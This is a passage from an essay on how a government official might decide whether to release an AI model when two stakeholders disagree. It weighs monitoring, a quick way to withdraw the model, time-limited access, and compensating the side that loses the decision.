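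She can make the middle option easier to defend by improving it. If better monitoring and a quick way to withdraw the model raised both scores to 95, A's stakes would have to be more than 19 times B's before preventing release became the better choice. Being able to withdraw the model matters especially because nobody can recall it once the public has downloaded it. A six-month limit on access can end on schedule, although that won't undo the losses of patients or businesses who needed the model during those months.

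Coefficient Giving uses a similar test when it funds work on AI. It diversifies its funding and supports projects that seem "robustly good across many different futures". A funder can decline any project that fails the test, but a government needs some rule on release, even if that rule is to do nothing.

There may be no rule that both sides can tolerate. A might believe that even a monitored release could lead to a catastrophe, while B might believe that any restriction would lead to thousands of deaths. The official then has to decide against one of them, but could compensate that person in another decision, for example by allowing the release and giving A's research programme more money. That would be a reasonable exchange if A feared a few costly accidents, but a larger research budget would not compensate A for a release that A fears could kill everyone.
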